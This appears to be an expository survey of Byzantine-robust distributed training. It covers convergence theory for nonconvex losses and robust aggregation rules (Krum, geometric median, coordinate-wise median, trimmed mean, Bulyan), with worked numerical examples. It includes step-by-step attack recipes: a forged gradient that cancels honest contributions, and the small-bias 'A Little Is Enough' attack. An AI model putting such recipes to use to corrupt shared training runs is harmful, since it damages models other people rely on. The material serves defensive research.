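# Byzantine-robust distributed training for nonconvex losses

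## Distributed gradient descent, Byzantine workers and what convergence means

Byzantine-robust distributed training is the study of how to train one model on many machines when some of them send wrong results, whether because of an attacker, a software bug or a failing chip. Researchers treat all these causes alike. They assume that a limited number of machines may behave in the worst possible way, and study what a training method can still guarantee. Most recent guarantees are for nonconvex losses, the kind neural networks have, where guarantees are weaker than one might expect even when no machine is faulty.

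Large models train on many machines because a single one is too small and too slow. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of that run, most of them due to GPU or memory faults. Those machines had a single owner, whereas the Agora system trains models over the internet on other people's hardware. In a 40-day run, 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter run that anyone with suitable hardware could join, so nobody could vouch for every participant.

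### One round of training

A model's parameters form a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. The loss $f(x)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters does on the training data, and the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, so in practice a machine estimates it from a small random sample, called a minibatch. Gradient descent with these estimates is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

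In the distributed version a server holds the parameters and $n$ workers hold the data. Round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters $x^{t-1}$ to all workers.
2. Each honest worker $i$ draws a minibatch from its own data, computes the gradient $g_i^t$ on it, and sends that vector back.
3. The server combines the $n$ vectors it has received into one, using an aggregation rule $A$.
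4. The server takes a step of size $\gamma$:

$$x^t = x^{t-1} - \gamma\, A(g_1^t, \ldots, g_n^t).$$

In ordinary training, $A$ is the plain average. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) studies the protocol in this synchronous form. The server treats a missing message as a vector of zeros, so a worker gains no special advantage by staying silent.

Today's large clusters usually have no such server. Their accelerators instead run an all-reduce, a collective operation that leaves every machine with the sum of all the machines' gradients. The update is mathematically the same average, so results about averaging still apply. Robust rules are harder to apply because most of them need to compare the $n$ separate vectors, and in a common form of all-reduce, partial sums travel round a ring and no machine ever receives those vectors separately.

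### The Byzantine worker

A Byzantine worker is a machine that may send the server any vector, knowing everything the other machines send. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes the task of reaching agreement among unreliable computers through a story about generals, some of them traitors, who must settle on a common decision.

Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and every honest vector, and that they can coordinate. Few real faults involve this much information. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the same work, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes alongside deliberate attack. The assumption broadens the guarantee, since one that holds against the best-informed adversary also holds against a less capable one and against undetected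 hardware faults. However, it is pessimistic about random faults.

The adversary is still limited in that the server is trustworthy, or replaced by several replicas, and the Byzantine workers are a minority. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, note that no guarantee is possible in general once half the workers or more are Byzantine. Suppose two camps of equal size consistently report plausible gradients, each for a different loss. The server cannot tell from the messages which camp is honest, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of the two possible cases.

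Papers differ on whether the same machines stay bad throughout training. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, count faulty machines per iteration, so the set may change between iterations. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, fix the set for the whole run because, if gradients are noisy and the bad machines can change every round, a worker's past record carries no information and no algorithm can drive the error to zero. To prevent workers from posing as somebody else, or as several workers at once, they propose registering all participants beforehand. This suits a company's own machines better than an open run in which peers come and go.

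Blanchard and colleagues reject checking the gradients as an alternative to defending against them. Having several machines repeat each computation so that the server can compare answers would cancel the gain from distributing the work. Covenant-72B uses less computation by having a validator test a subset of the submitted updates on small batches of data and score each by how much it lowers the loss. But the validator needs trusted data, and most of the theory assumes that the server has none.

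### Smoothness, noise and stationary points

With Byzantine workers present, the server cannot sensibly aim to minimise the average loss over all $n$ workers, since a Byzantine worker's data may be worthless or invented. The target is the average loss of the honest ones,

$$f_H(x) = \frac{1}{n-b}\sum_{i \in H} f_i(x),$$

where $b$ is the number of Byzantine workers, $H$ is the set of honest workers and $f_i$ is the loss on worker $i$'s data. The server has to do this without knowing who is in $H$.

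The theory makes two standard assumptions. The first is $L$-smoothness, which means that $\lVert \nabla f_H(x) - \nabla f_H(y) \rVert \le L \lVert x - y \rVert$ for all $x$ and $y$. The gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the gradient at the start of a short enough step is a good approximation throughout the step. The second assumption is that gradient noise is bounded. An honest worker's minibatch gradient equals its true gradient on average, with variance at most $\sigma^2$, and larger minibatches make $\sigma^2$ smaller.

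A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. For a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, every stationary point is a global minimum. For a nonconvex loss, it may be a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes convergence in the nonconvex case as reaching a point from which gradient information alone may offer no further progress.

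Theorists settle for a small gradient because getting close to the lowest possible loss is infeasible in the worst case. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) compares the two goals. If the loss is only assumed to be smooth in the sense above, getting within $\epsilon$ of its lowest possible value can require a number of queries that grows like $(1/\epsilon)^d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100 parameters, that is about $10^{100}$ queries. Noise-free gradient descent finds a point with gradient norm at most $\epsilon$ in at most $2L\Delta/\epsilon^2$ steps, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. For the same $\epsilon$ and $L = \Delta = 1$, that is 200 steps, whatever the number of parameters.

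A small gradient does not imply a good model. Carmon and colleagues say this plainly for arbitrary smooth functions, but they defend the criterion for two reasons. In some problems, such as phase retrieval and matrix completion, suitable stationary points are provably close to the global minimum. For neural networks the justification is empirical, because it relies on local search doing well in practice.

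The measure of success in what follows is the stationarity error,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f_H(x^t) \rVert^2,$$

the squared gradient norm averaged over $T$ steps, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value over the random minibatches. Because it is an average over the run, it describes a step picked at random. The final model, which is the one people usually keep, could be worse.

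### The attack-free rate

With every worker honest and the server taking the plain average, a short calculation gives the rate against which to judge all robust methods. Smoothness implies that a step from $x$ to $x - \gamma g$ satisfies

$$f(x - \gamma g) \le f(x) - \gamma \langle \nabla f(x), g\rangle + \frac{L\gamma^2}{2}\lVert g \rVert^2.$$

The average $g$ of $n$ independent minibatch gradients has mean $\nabla f(x)$ and variance at most $\sigma^2/n$. So, for $\gamma \le 1/L$, each step lowers the loss in expectation by at least $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 - \frac{L\gamma^2\sigma^2}{2n}$. The total fall over the run cannot exceed $\Delta$. Adding up $T$ steps and rearranging,

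$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(x^t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2\Delta}{\gamma T} + \frac{L\gamma\sigma^2}{n}.$$

A larger step size shrinks the first term and increases the second. The minimum of the right-hand side over step sizes is $2\sigma\sqrt{2L\Delta/(nT)}$, which is of order $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$ if $L$ and $\Delta$ are treated as constants.

With $L = \Delta = 1$, $\sigma = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the bound is about 0.28 for one worker and 0.028 for a hundred. One worker would need a million steps, a hundred times as many, to reach 0.028. This linear speed-up is the mathematical reason for adding machines. *Parallel Restarted SGD with Faster Convergence and Less Communication* (2018) obtains a bound of the same order even when the workers average only occasionally, provided $T$ is larger than $n^3$.

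The speed-up from adding workers is limited because the step size cannot exceed $1/L$, so a term of order $L\Delta/T$ remains however many workers we add. *Extrapolation for Large-batch Training in Deep Learning* (2020) describes the turning point as a critical batch size, beyond which more samples per step have less effect. In the example, this point is at about half a million workers, if each still contributes one minibatch per step.

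No method can improve on the $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$ rate in the worst case under these assumptions. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $L\Delta\sigma^2/\epsilon^4$ stochastic gradients to bring the gradient norm down to $\epsilon$. The $n$ workers supply $nT$ gradients in $T$ steps, and setting $nT$ equal to this bound and solving for $\epsilon^2$ gives the same rate. Variance-reduction methods exploit a further assumption, that the noisy gradients themselves vary smoothly with $x$, which lowers the requirement to order $1/\epsilon^3$.

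Byzantine workers can slow convergence relative to this benchmark, or they can leave an error floor, a part of the stationarity error that does not shrink however many steps the server takes. The bound of Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, for instance, has the two terms derived above, with slightly different constants, plus a third term, the floor, which contains neither $\gamma$ nor $T$. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) bounds the gradient norm for a method that orthogonalises the momentum before each step, and that bound also has a floor, proportional to the fraction of Byzantine workers.

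### Notation

The symbols below keep the same meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | number of workers |
| $b$ | number of Byzantine workers |
| $\delta$ | fraction of Byzantine workers, $b/n$ |
| $\sigma^2$ | gradient noise: bound on the variance of an honest worker's minibatch gradient around its own true gradient |
| $G, B$ | data heterogeneity: the average squared difference between honest workers' true gradients and their mean is at most $G^2 + B^2$ times the squared norm of that mean |
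| $\kappa$ | robustness of an aggregation rule: its squared distance from the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared spread of the honest vectors |
| $\beta$ | weight on the past in worker momentum, a running average that a worker sends in place of its fresh gradient |
| $T$ | number of steps |

Notation varies across the literature. Blanchard and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues write $f$ for $b$, which clashes with $f$ for the loss. Chen and colleagues write $m$ for $n$ and $q$ for $b$. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) uses $\alpha$ for the fraction $\delta$, $m$ for the number of machines, and $n$ for the number of data points on each machine, so a rate there that improves with $n$ improves with more data per machine, not more workers. Karimireddy and colleagues often write $\alpha$ for $1 - \beta$.

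The most confusing symbols are $G$ and $B$. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) uses $B$ for the number of Byzantine workers and $G$ for the number of honest ones, so its attack-free rate $\sigma/\sqrt{GT}$ is the familiar $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$. Ruan and colleagues use nearly the same notation as the table, but their $\delta$ is a free constant in the choice of step size. Their main rates lack the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ because they set the step size without regard to $n$. Tuning the step size restores the factor in the attack-free case.

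### One bad worker can steer any weighted average

Plain averaging has no resistance whatever. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule of the form $A(v_1,\ldots,v_n) = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$ with fixed nonzero weights $\lambda_i$. Let worker $n$ be Byzantine and let $u$ be the vector it wants the server to use. It sends

$$v_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i v_i\Big).$$

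Substituting this into the rule cancels every honest contribution and leaves exactly $u$.

Suppose five workers report to a server that averages their gradients, and the four honest gradients are $(1,2)$, $(3,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,3)$. They sum to $(8,8)$, with mean $(2,2)$. To make the model climb the loss instead of descending it, the fifth worker picks a target average $u = (-2,-2)$ and sends $5u - (8,8) = (-18,-18)$. The server computes $(8-18)/5 = -2$ in each coordinate, so its step is as long as the honest mean would give but in the opposite direction. The fifth worker doesn't need to know the other gradients exactly, because an error in its estimate of their sum shifts the average by only a fifth of that error, and by less when there are more workers.

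Changing the weights does not help unless the server can identify the bad worker and give it a weight of zero. But the forged vector in the example is about 25 units long, while the honest ones are between 2.2 and 3.6, which suggests the simple fix of shrinking any vector longer than the median length to that length. The forged vector becomes roughly $(-2.5,-2.5)$ and the average is near $(1.1, 1.1)$, shorter than it should be but in the right direction. The Covenant-72B run used a safeguard of this type, scaling contributions relative to their median norm so that no single participant could dominate.

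Capping lengths is no longer a linear rule, so the proof does not apply to it, but Byzantine workers can still stall training. Close to a stationary point, the true gradient is small and the honest vectors are mostly noise, with lengths around $\sigma$. Byzantine vectors of the same length, all pointing uphill, pull the average by $\delta\sigma$, and progress stops roughly where the true gradient norm has fallen to $\delta\sigma/(1-\delta)$. With $\sigma = 10$ and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, the squared gradient norm stays near 1.2 however many more steps are run, about forty times the 0.028 that a hundred honest workers could guarantee in 10,000 steps.

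## The first robust aggregation rules, 2017–2018

Capping the length of each vector limits how far a Byzantine worker can shift the aggregate, but still lets it choose the direction. The rules researchers proposed in 2017 and 2018 compare the vectors with one another and discard outliers or limit their influence. This relies on the honest vectors clustering around one true gradient, so the early analyses assume that all honest workers draw data from the same distribution.

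The same small example illustrates all the rules. Seven workers report gradients with two entries, and one worker is Byzantine, so $n=7$ and $b=1$. Workers 1 to 6 are honest and send $(0,2)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,4)$, $(3,1)$, $(4,2)$ and $(7,2)$, whose mean is $(3,2)$. Worker 7 uses the forging recipe from the previous section and sends $(-39,-26)$. The plain average is then $(-3,-2)$, the negative of the honest mean.

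### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues show that two Byzantine workers can defeat the obvious rule of picking the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One worker sends a vector far from the rest, which drags the overall mean away from the honest cluster, and the other sends that mean. The server picks the mean because it minimises the sum of squared distances. Searching for the tightest group of $n-b$ vectors would resist this attack, but the number of groups to check grows exponentially with $n$.

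Their own rule, Krum, is named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. It ignores remote vectors when scoring each candidate:

1. For each vector $v_i$, find the $n-b-2$ other vectors closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances from $v_i$ to those neighbours. The sum is the score of $v_i$.
3. Output the vector with the lowest score. Ties go to the lowest-numbered worker.

In the example, each vector is scored against its four nearest neighbours. For worker 2's vector, these come from workers 4, 1, 5 and 3, at squared distances 1, 5, 5 and 9, which sum to a score of 20. The other honest workers score 39, 35, 23, 24 and 81, and worker 7 scores 9,789. Krum outputs the vector with the lowest score, which is worker 2's, $(2,1)$.

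With $n$ workers, of which $b$ are Byzantine, Krum requires $2b+2<n$, which allows up to 48 Byzantine workers out of 100. The server compares every pair of the workers' $d$-dimensional vectors, which takes on the order of $n^2(d+\log n)$ operations.

The difficult case in the proof is a Byzantine winner. An honest vector has $n-b-2$ neighbours and therefore $b+1$ non-neighbours, at least one of which is honest. Any Byzantine vector among its neighbours is no further away than that honest non-neighbour. This bounds the honest scores in terms of the spread of the honest vectors alone. A Byzantine winner must have a score at least as low, so it cannot be far from the honest vectors.

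Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a condition on direction. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $A$ the output of the rule. They call a rule Byzantine-resilient with angle $\varphi < 90°$ if

$$\langle \mathbb{E}A,\, g\rangle \ \ge\ (1-\sin\varphi)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \ >\ 0,$$

and if the second, third and fourth moments of $\lVert A\rVert$ are bounded in terms of those of an honest gradient. In other words, the average step must go downhill, and the steps must not be wildly variable. Krum meets the condition whenever

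$$\eta(n,b)\,\sqrt{d}\,s < \lVert g\rVert, \qquad \eta(n,b)=\sqrt{2\left(n-b+\frac{b(n-b-2)+b^2(n-b-1)}{n-2b-2}\right)},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single coordinate. The product $\sqrt{d}\,s$ is the noise of the whole vector, the quantity called $\sigma$ in the notation table. The angle is given by $\sin\varphi = \eta\sigma/\lVert g\rVert$, and $\eta$ grows like $\sqrt n$ for a fixed number of Byzantine workers and like $n$ for a fixed fraction of them.

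The condition usually fails near a stationary point, where $\lVert g\rVert$ goes to zero but $\sigma$ usually doesn't. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 21. If $\sigma=10$, as in the earlier examples, the guarantee no longer applies once the gradient norm falls below about 208, or a squared norm of about 43,000. Since $\sigma$ falls with the inverse square root of the minibatch size, each worker would need a minibatch about 1.5 million times as large to keep the condition true down to the attack-free squared norm of 0.028.

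The convergence theorem for Krum guarantees that the gradient converges to zero almost surely, but one of its assumptions is that $\eta\sigma(x)\le\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\sin\varphi$ at every $x$, which forces the noise to vanish at every stationary point. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the theorem to mean that training reaches a region where the gradient norm is at most $\eta\sigma$ and the loss is "almost flat". *Fall of Empires* (2019) adds that the better SGD converges, the less likely the condition is to hold.

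The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out. In the seven-worker example, $\eta$ is 4.2 and the honest spread is about 2.4, so their product is about 10. That is far above the honest mean's length of 3.6, yet Krum's output still points downhill. But some such condition is hard to avoid for a rule that uses only the current vectors because, as *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) explains, the Byzantine minority controls the result if the honest majority looks random.

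Krum has another drawback, even when nobody attacks. It uses one worker's gradient and discards the rest, so the noise is that of a single worker and adding machines does not speed up training. Blanchard and colleagues therefore propose running Krum $m$ times, removing the winner each time, and averaging the $m$ winners. Their condition $n-m>2b+2$ allows $m=2$ in the example. The winners are workers 2 and 5, and their average, $(3,1.5)$, is much closer to the honest mean. A variant that needs less computation calculates the scores once and averages the $m$ best vectors. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) first proved this variant robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, although practitioners had long preferred averaging several winners to plain Krum.

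### Geometric median of means

The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest sum of distances to them. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the mean instead. Each point pulls on the geometric median with the same force, however far away it is. The direction of an outlier therefore matters, but moving it further out has almost no additional effect.

Chen and colleagues combine the geometric median with averaging:

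1. Divide the $n$ workers into $k$ groups of equal size, once and for all.
2. Average the gradients within each group.
3. Output the geometric median of the $k$ group averages.

With $k=1$ this is the plain average, and with $k=n$ it is the geometric median of the individual vectors. For the seven workers in the example, the only other choice that gives equal groups is $k=7$, and the output is about $(2.45, 1.37)$. Suppose the server instead groups workers 1 and 2, workers 3 and 4, and workers 5 to 7. The group averages are $(1,1.5)$, $(2.5,2.5)$ and $(-9.3,-7.3)$. These lie almost on a line, so their geometric median is the middle point, $(1,1.5)$. The bad worker has corrupted the average that includes workers 5 and 6, and the result is further from $(3,2)$ than with $k=7$.

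Chen and colleagues divide the workers into $k$ groups, with $k$ slightly larger than twice the number $b$ of Byzantine workers, so most groups stay clean even if every Byzantine worker lands in a different group. The average gradient of a clean group is less noisy than a single worker's gradient. By the supporting lemma, if at most a fraction $a<1/2$ of the points lie farther than $r$ from the true value, the geometric median is within $\frac{2(1-a)}{1-2a}\,r$ of that value. The factor multiplying $r$ is 3 for $a=1/4$ and goes to infinity as $a$ approaches one half.

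The method tolerates any $b$ with $2(1+\epsilon)b\le n$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, so $b$ can be just under half of $n$. The geometric median has no closed formula, but a good approximation takes little computation. If each worker holds $N$ samples, the server's work per round is of order $nd+bd\log^3(nN)$.

Chen and colleagues prove that the parameters come within order $\sqrt{db/(nN)}$ of the best ones, compared with $\sqrt{d/(nN)}$ when all workers are honest. They assume more samples per group than the model has parameters and a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, so the result does not cover neural networks. However, the rule works on any set of vectors, and later research proved nonconvex guarantees for it.

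### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The server can also aggregate each coordinate separately. This reduces the problem to one dimension, where the median is an old and well-understood defence. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* analyses two such rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the $n$ values in each coordinate. The trimmed mean discards the same fixed share of values at the top and bottom and averages the rest. It must discard at least $b$ values at each end, so unlike the median, it requires an upper bound on $b$.

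In the example, the sorted first coordinates are $-39, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7$ and the sorted second coordinates are $-26, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4$. The median is $(2,2)$, a vector that nobody sent. Trimming one value at each end and averaging the other five gives $(2.2,1.6)$.

The trimmed mean has removed the outlier, but also an honest 7 and an honest 4, so the result is too low in both coordinates. This bias arises whenever all the bad values lie on the same side. In *Phocas*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) propose correcting it by averaging the $n-b$ values nearest to the trimmed mean, which here gives $(3,2)$. They also tested an attack in which 6 of 20 vectors were a huge multiple of the negative sum of the honest gradients. Trimmed mean converged to bad solutions, while Phocas did as well as training without failures.

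Both coordinate-wise rules take little compute. Sorting every coordinate takes on the order of $nd\log n$ operations, and selection algorithms bring this close to the $nd$ needed for averaging. The rules can also tolerate some corruption that affects every worker, which the Byzantine model does not cover. Xie and colleagues flipped bits in one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates. They spread the damage across the workers, so every worker's vector was corrupted even though no coordinate had more than one bad value. Trimmed mean and Phocas withstood this, but Krum did not. Xie and colleagues also proved that any rule that outputs one of the received vectors must fail in this setting.

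### What the coordinate-wise rules guarantee

The nonconvex theorem of *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* uses a different setting from that of Blanchard and colleagues. Each honest worker holds a fixed set of $N$ samples, all drawn independently from one distribution, and sends the full gradient over them in every round. There is therefore no minibatch noise, and honest vectors differ only because each worker's sample is finite. The loss $F$ is the expected loss on new data from the same distribution.

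For the coordinate-wise median, let $V^2$ bound the variance of the gradient on one sample and let $S$ bound the skewness of each of its coordinates. Define

$$\rho = O\!\left(V\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{d\log(\cdot)}{nN}}+\frac{S}{N}\right)\right),$$

where the logarithm depends on the amount of data and the size of the parameter space. With step size $1/L$, after $2L\Delta/\rho^2$ steps,

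$$\min_{t}\ \lVert\nabla F(x^t)\rVert \le \sqrt2\,\rho$$

with high probability. Here $\Delta$ is again the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one, so the number of steps matches what noise-free gradient descent needs to reach a gradient norm of $\rho$. The theorem promises one good point somewhere along the run, which is weaker than a bound on the average over the run.

For trimmed mean the theorem has the same form. The skewness term disappears, in return for the assumption that the gradient's coordinates have no heavy tails. If the server trims a share proportional to $\delta$ and we leave out $d$ and the logarithms, the gradient norm is of order

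$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

for trimmed mean, with a further $1/N$ for the median. A single worker's sampling error is about $1/\sqrt N$. The second term is what remains of this error after averaging over $n$ workers, and the first is the bias that a fraction $\delta$ of liars can introduce. With 100 workers, 10,000 samples each and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, both terms equal 0.001, so the Byzantine workers double the error of honest training.

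The median's extra term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. An average over $N$ samples becomes less skewed as $N$ grows, and the extra term no longer dominates once $N$ exceeds the number of workers. The term can be large at the small minibatch sizes of ordinary SGD, and Karimireddy, He and Jaggi later showed that skewed noise can make the median fail even without an attacker.

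*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* also proves that no algorithm can estimate a Gaussian mean with error below order $\delta/\sqrt N+\sqrt{d/(nN)}$. So the dependence on $\delta$, $n$ and $N$ is the best possible, up to logarithms, but the dependence on $d$ is not. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the Byzantine term as order $\delta\sqrt d/\sqrt N$ for the median and $\delta d/\sqrt N$ for trimmed mean. For iterative filtering, a method from robust statistics that removes outliers in repeated passes and needs more computation, the term is $\sqrt{\delta}/\sqrt N$, which doesn't depend on $d$. For a million parameters and $\delta=0.1$, the factors in front of $1/\sqrt N$ are 100 for the median, 100,000 for trimmed mean and 0.3 for iterative filtering.

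The median theorem has a side condition that is worse still for large models. It requires

$$\delta+\sqrt{\frac{d\log(\cdot)}{(1-\delta)n}}+\frac{0.47\,S}{\sqrt N}<\frac12,$$

which can hold only if there are several times more workers than parameters. No neural network run comes anywhere near that. For such models the case for the median rested on experiments, and these were mild. In one, 40 machines trained a logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the 5% of machines that were Byzantine computed honest gradients on wrong labels, with each digit $y$ replaced by $9-y$. Test accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with trimmed mean.

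### Hiding in one coordinate

In 2018 El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, objected that Krum and other rules based on distance leave an attacker too much room when $d$ is large. Suppose the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $s$. Two honest vectors differ by a little in every coordinate, and over $d$ coordinates the squared differences add up to about $2ds^2$. Now let a Byzantine worker send the average of the honest vectors with one coordinate shifted by $t$. If there are many honest workers, that average is close to the true gradient, and the squared distance from the forged vector to an honest one is about

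$$ds^2+t^2.$$

For any $t$ below $\sqrt d\,s$, this is less than $2ds^2$, so the forged vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another. It therefore gets the lowest Krum score, and the server uses it. With a million parameters and $s=0.01$, the attacker can shift one parameter's gradient by almost 10, which is a thousand times the usual noise in that coordinate.

This is consistent with the theorem about Krum. The forged vector's error has length up to $\sqrt d\,s=\sigma$, the typical length of an honest gradient's error. But honest noise changes from round to round and largely cancels, while the attacker can push the same parameter in the same direction every time. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that on a nonconvex loss this can lead SGD to a region where it converges properly but the model is useless.

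Their remedy, Bulyan, applies a distance-based rule first and a coordinate-wise one afterwards:

1. Run Krum on the received vectors, move the winner to a selected set, and repeat on the remaining vectors until the set holds $n-2b$ vectors.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values and average the $n-4b$ values closest to it.

In the example, Krum selects workers 2, 5, 1, 3 and 4 in that order. Only three vectors are left in the last round, and the formula $n-b-2$ gives them no neighbours, so every score is zero and the choice depends on the tie-break, which could have selected worker 7. The selected first coordinates are $0,2,2,3,4$, with median 2, and the three values closest to the median average 2.33. The same calculation on the second coordinates gives 1.67. If worker 7 had been selected, the second step would have dropped its values, because they are the furthest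 from the median in both coordinates.

Bulyan requires $n\ge4b+3$ so that the selected set has at least $2b+3$ members. Even if all $b$ Byzantine vectors get in, honest values then form a clear majority in every coordinate. A spike in one coordinate is far from the median there, so the server discards it. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the error in each coordinate is at most of order $\sigma/\sqrt d$, down from $\sigma$. The server can reuse the pairwise distances from round to round, so the computation stays at order $n^2d$. The main drawback is that the tolerated share of Byzantine workers falls from almost half to less than a quarter. Bulyan also needs larger minibatches, but with large enough ones it trained about as well in their experiments as averaging only the honest gradients.

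| Rule | Output in the example | Distance from $(3,2)$ | Server cost per round | Most Byzantine workers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $(-3,-2)$ | 7.21 | $nd$ | 0 |
| Krum | $(2,1)$ | 1.41 | $n^2(d+\log n)$ | 48 |
| Geometric median, $k=n$ | $(2.45,1.37)$ | 0.84 | $nd+bd\log^3(nN)$, with $k$ just above $2b$ | 49 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $(2,2)$ | 1.00 | about $nd$ | 49 |
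| Trimmed mean | $(2.2,1.6)$ | 0.89 | $nd$ to $nd\log n$ | 49 |
| Bulyan | $(2.33,1.67)$ | 0.75 | $n^2d$ | 24 |

The distances depend on the example, so they cannot be used to rank the rules. The last column gives only the limit on $b$, and the theorems also require the conditions described above.

Bulyan prevents an attacker from putting all of the error into one parameter, but it leaves the total error about the same. The attacker can still spread small errors over every parameter, and if each of $d$ coordinates is off by $\sigma/\sqrt d$, the whole vector is off by $\sigma$.

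### Bounding the error of each step

By the end of 2018 most of the field had settled on a simple plan: choose a rule whose output is always close to the true gradient, and let ordinary gradient descent do the rest. Xie and colleagues state it in its most general form. Suppose that in every round the expected squared distance between the rule's output $a$ and the true gradient is at most $D$. For a step size $\gamma\le1/L$, smoothness gives

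$$f(x-\gamma a)\le f(x)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert a-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2.$$

Adding this up over $T$ steps and rearranging gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\lVert\nabla f(x^t)\rVert^2\le\frac{2\Delta}{\gamma T}+D.$$

The argument does not require convexity and works for any rule, so only $D$ remains to be computed. For 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the formulas in *Phocas* give about $1{,}040\,\sigma^2$ for Krum and $0.31\,\sigma^2$ for trimmed mean. Much of Krum's figure comes from a loose proof, which adds up the possible errors of all candidates even though Krum selects only one. Bareilles and colleagues have since obtained a constant that does not grow with $n$ when the Byzantine fraction is fixed.

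There was also reason to doubt that much better guarantees were possible. Yin and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can learn about the loss only by requesting gradients, each of which may be wrong by up to some length $r$, it cannot guarantee a gradient norm below $r/2$. Some floor is inevitable because wherever the true gradient is shorter than $r$, the algorithm may receive zero and have no direction to follow. They also show that errors of this size can create a fake local minimum near a saddle point, and they add random perturbations to escape from it. But this method, too, takes the error at each step as given. One exception was *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), which judges workers by their accumulated record, but its guarantees cover only convex losses.

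With no Byzantine workers, plain averaging has $D=\sigma^2/n$, so the bound leaves a floor of $\sigma^2/n$ whatever the step size. The corresponding term in the previous section was $L\gamma\sigma^2/n$, which shrinks to zero with the step size. That calculation used the fact that honest noise is zero on average and cancels over many steps. The bound with $D$ allows for errors that point the same way at every step, as a Byzantine worker's can. In February 2019, *A Little Is Enough* presented an attack that stays within the honest spread in every round and still defeats Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan.

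## Small-bias attacks that add up over many steps, 2019 onwards

*A Little Is Enough*, by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, presents an attack that hides in the variation among honest workers' gradients. In every coordinate, the Byzantine workers report values slightly to one side of the honest mean, closer to it than some honest values are. This changes the update only slightly in a single round, but the damage builds up because the attackers push in the same direction every round.

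### Hiding among the honest values

The attack works as follows.

1. For each coordinate $j$, estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ of the honest values.
2. Form the vector with entries $\mu_j + z s_j$, using the same $z$ in every coordinate.
3. Have all $b$ Byzantine workers send that vector.

The attacker needs less information than the Byzantine model allows. Its workers can estimate both quantities from honest gradients computed on their own data, without seeing other workers' messages. In the experiments, workers send updated parameters instead of gradients, which changes only the scale and sign of the shift.

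A larger $z$ does more harm but is easier to filter out. *A Little Is Enough* sets $z$ so that the forged value becomes the median. For this, more than half of all values must lie at or beyond the forged one, so besides its own $b$ workers the attacker needs

$$q = \lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1 - b$$

honest values that happen to lie further out. Assuming that honest values follow a normal distribution, with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, the formula takes the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z) < (n-q)/n$.

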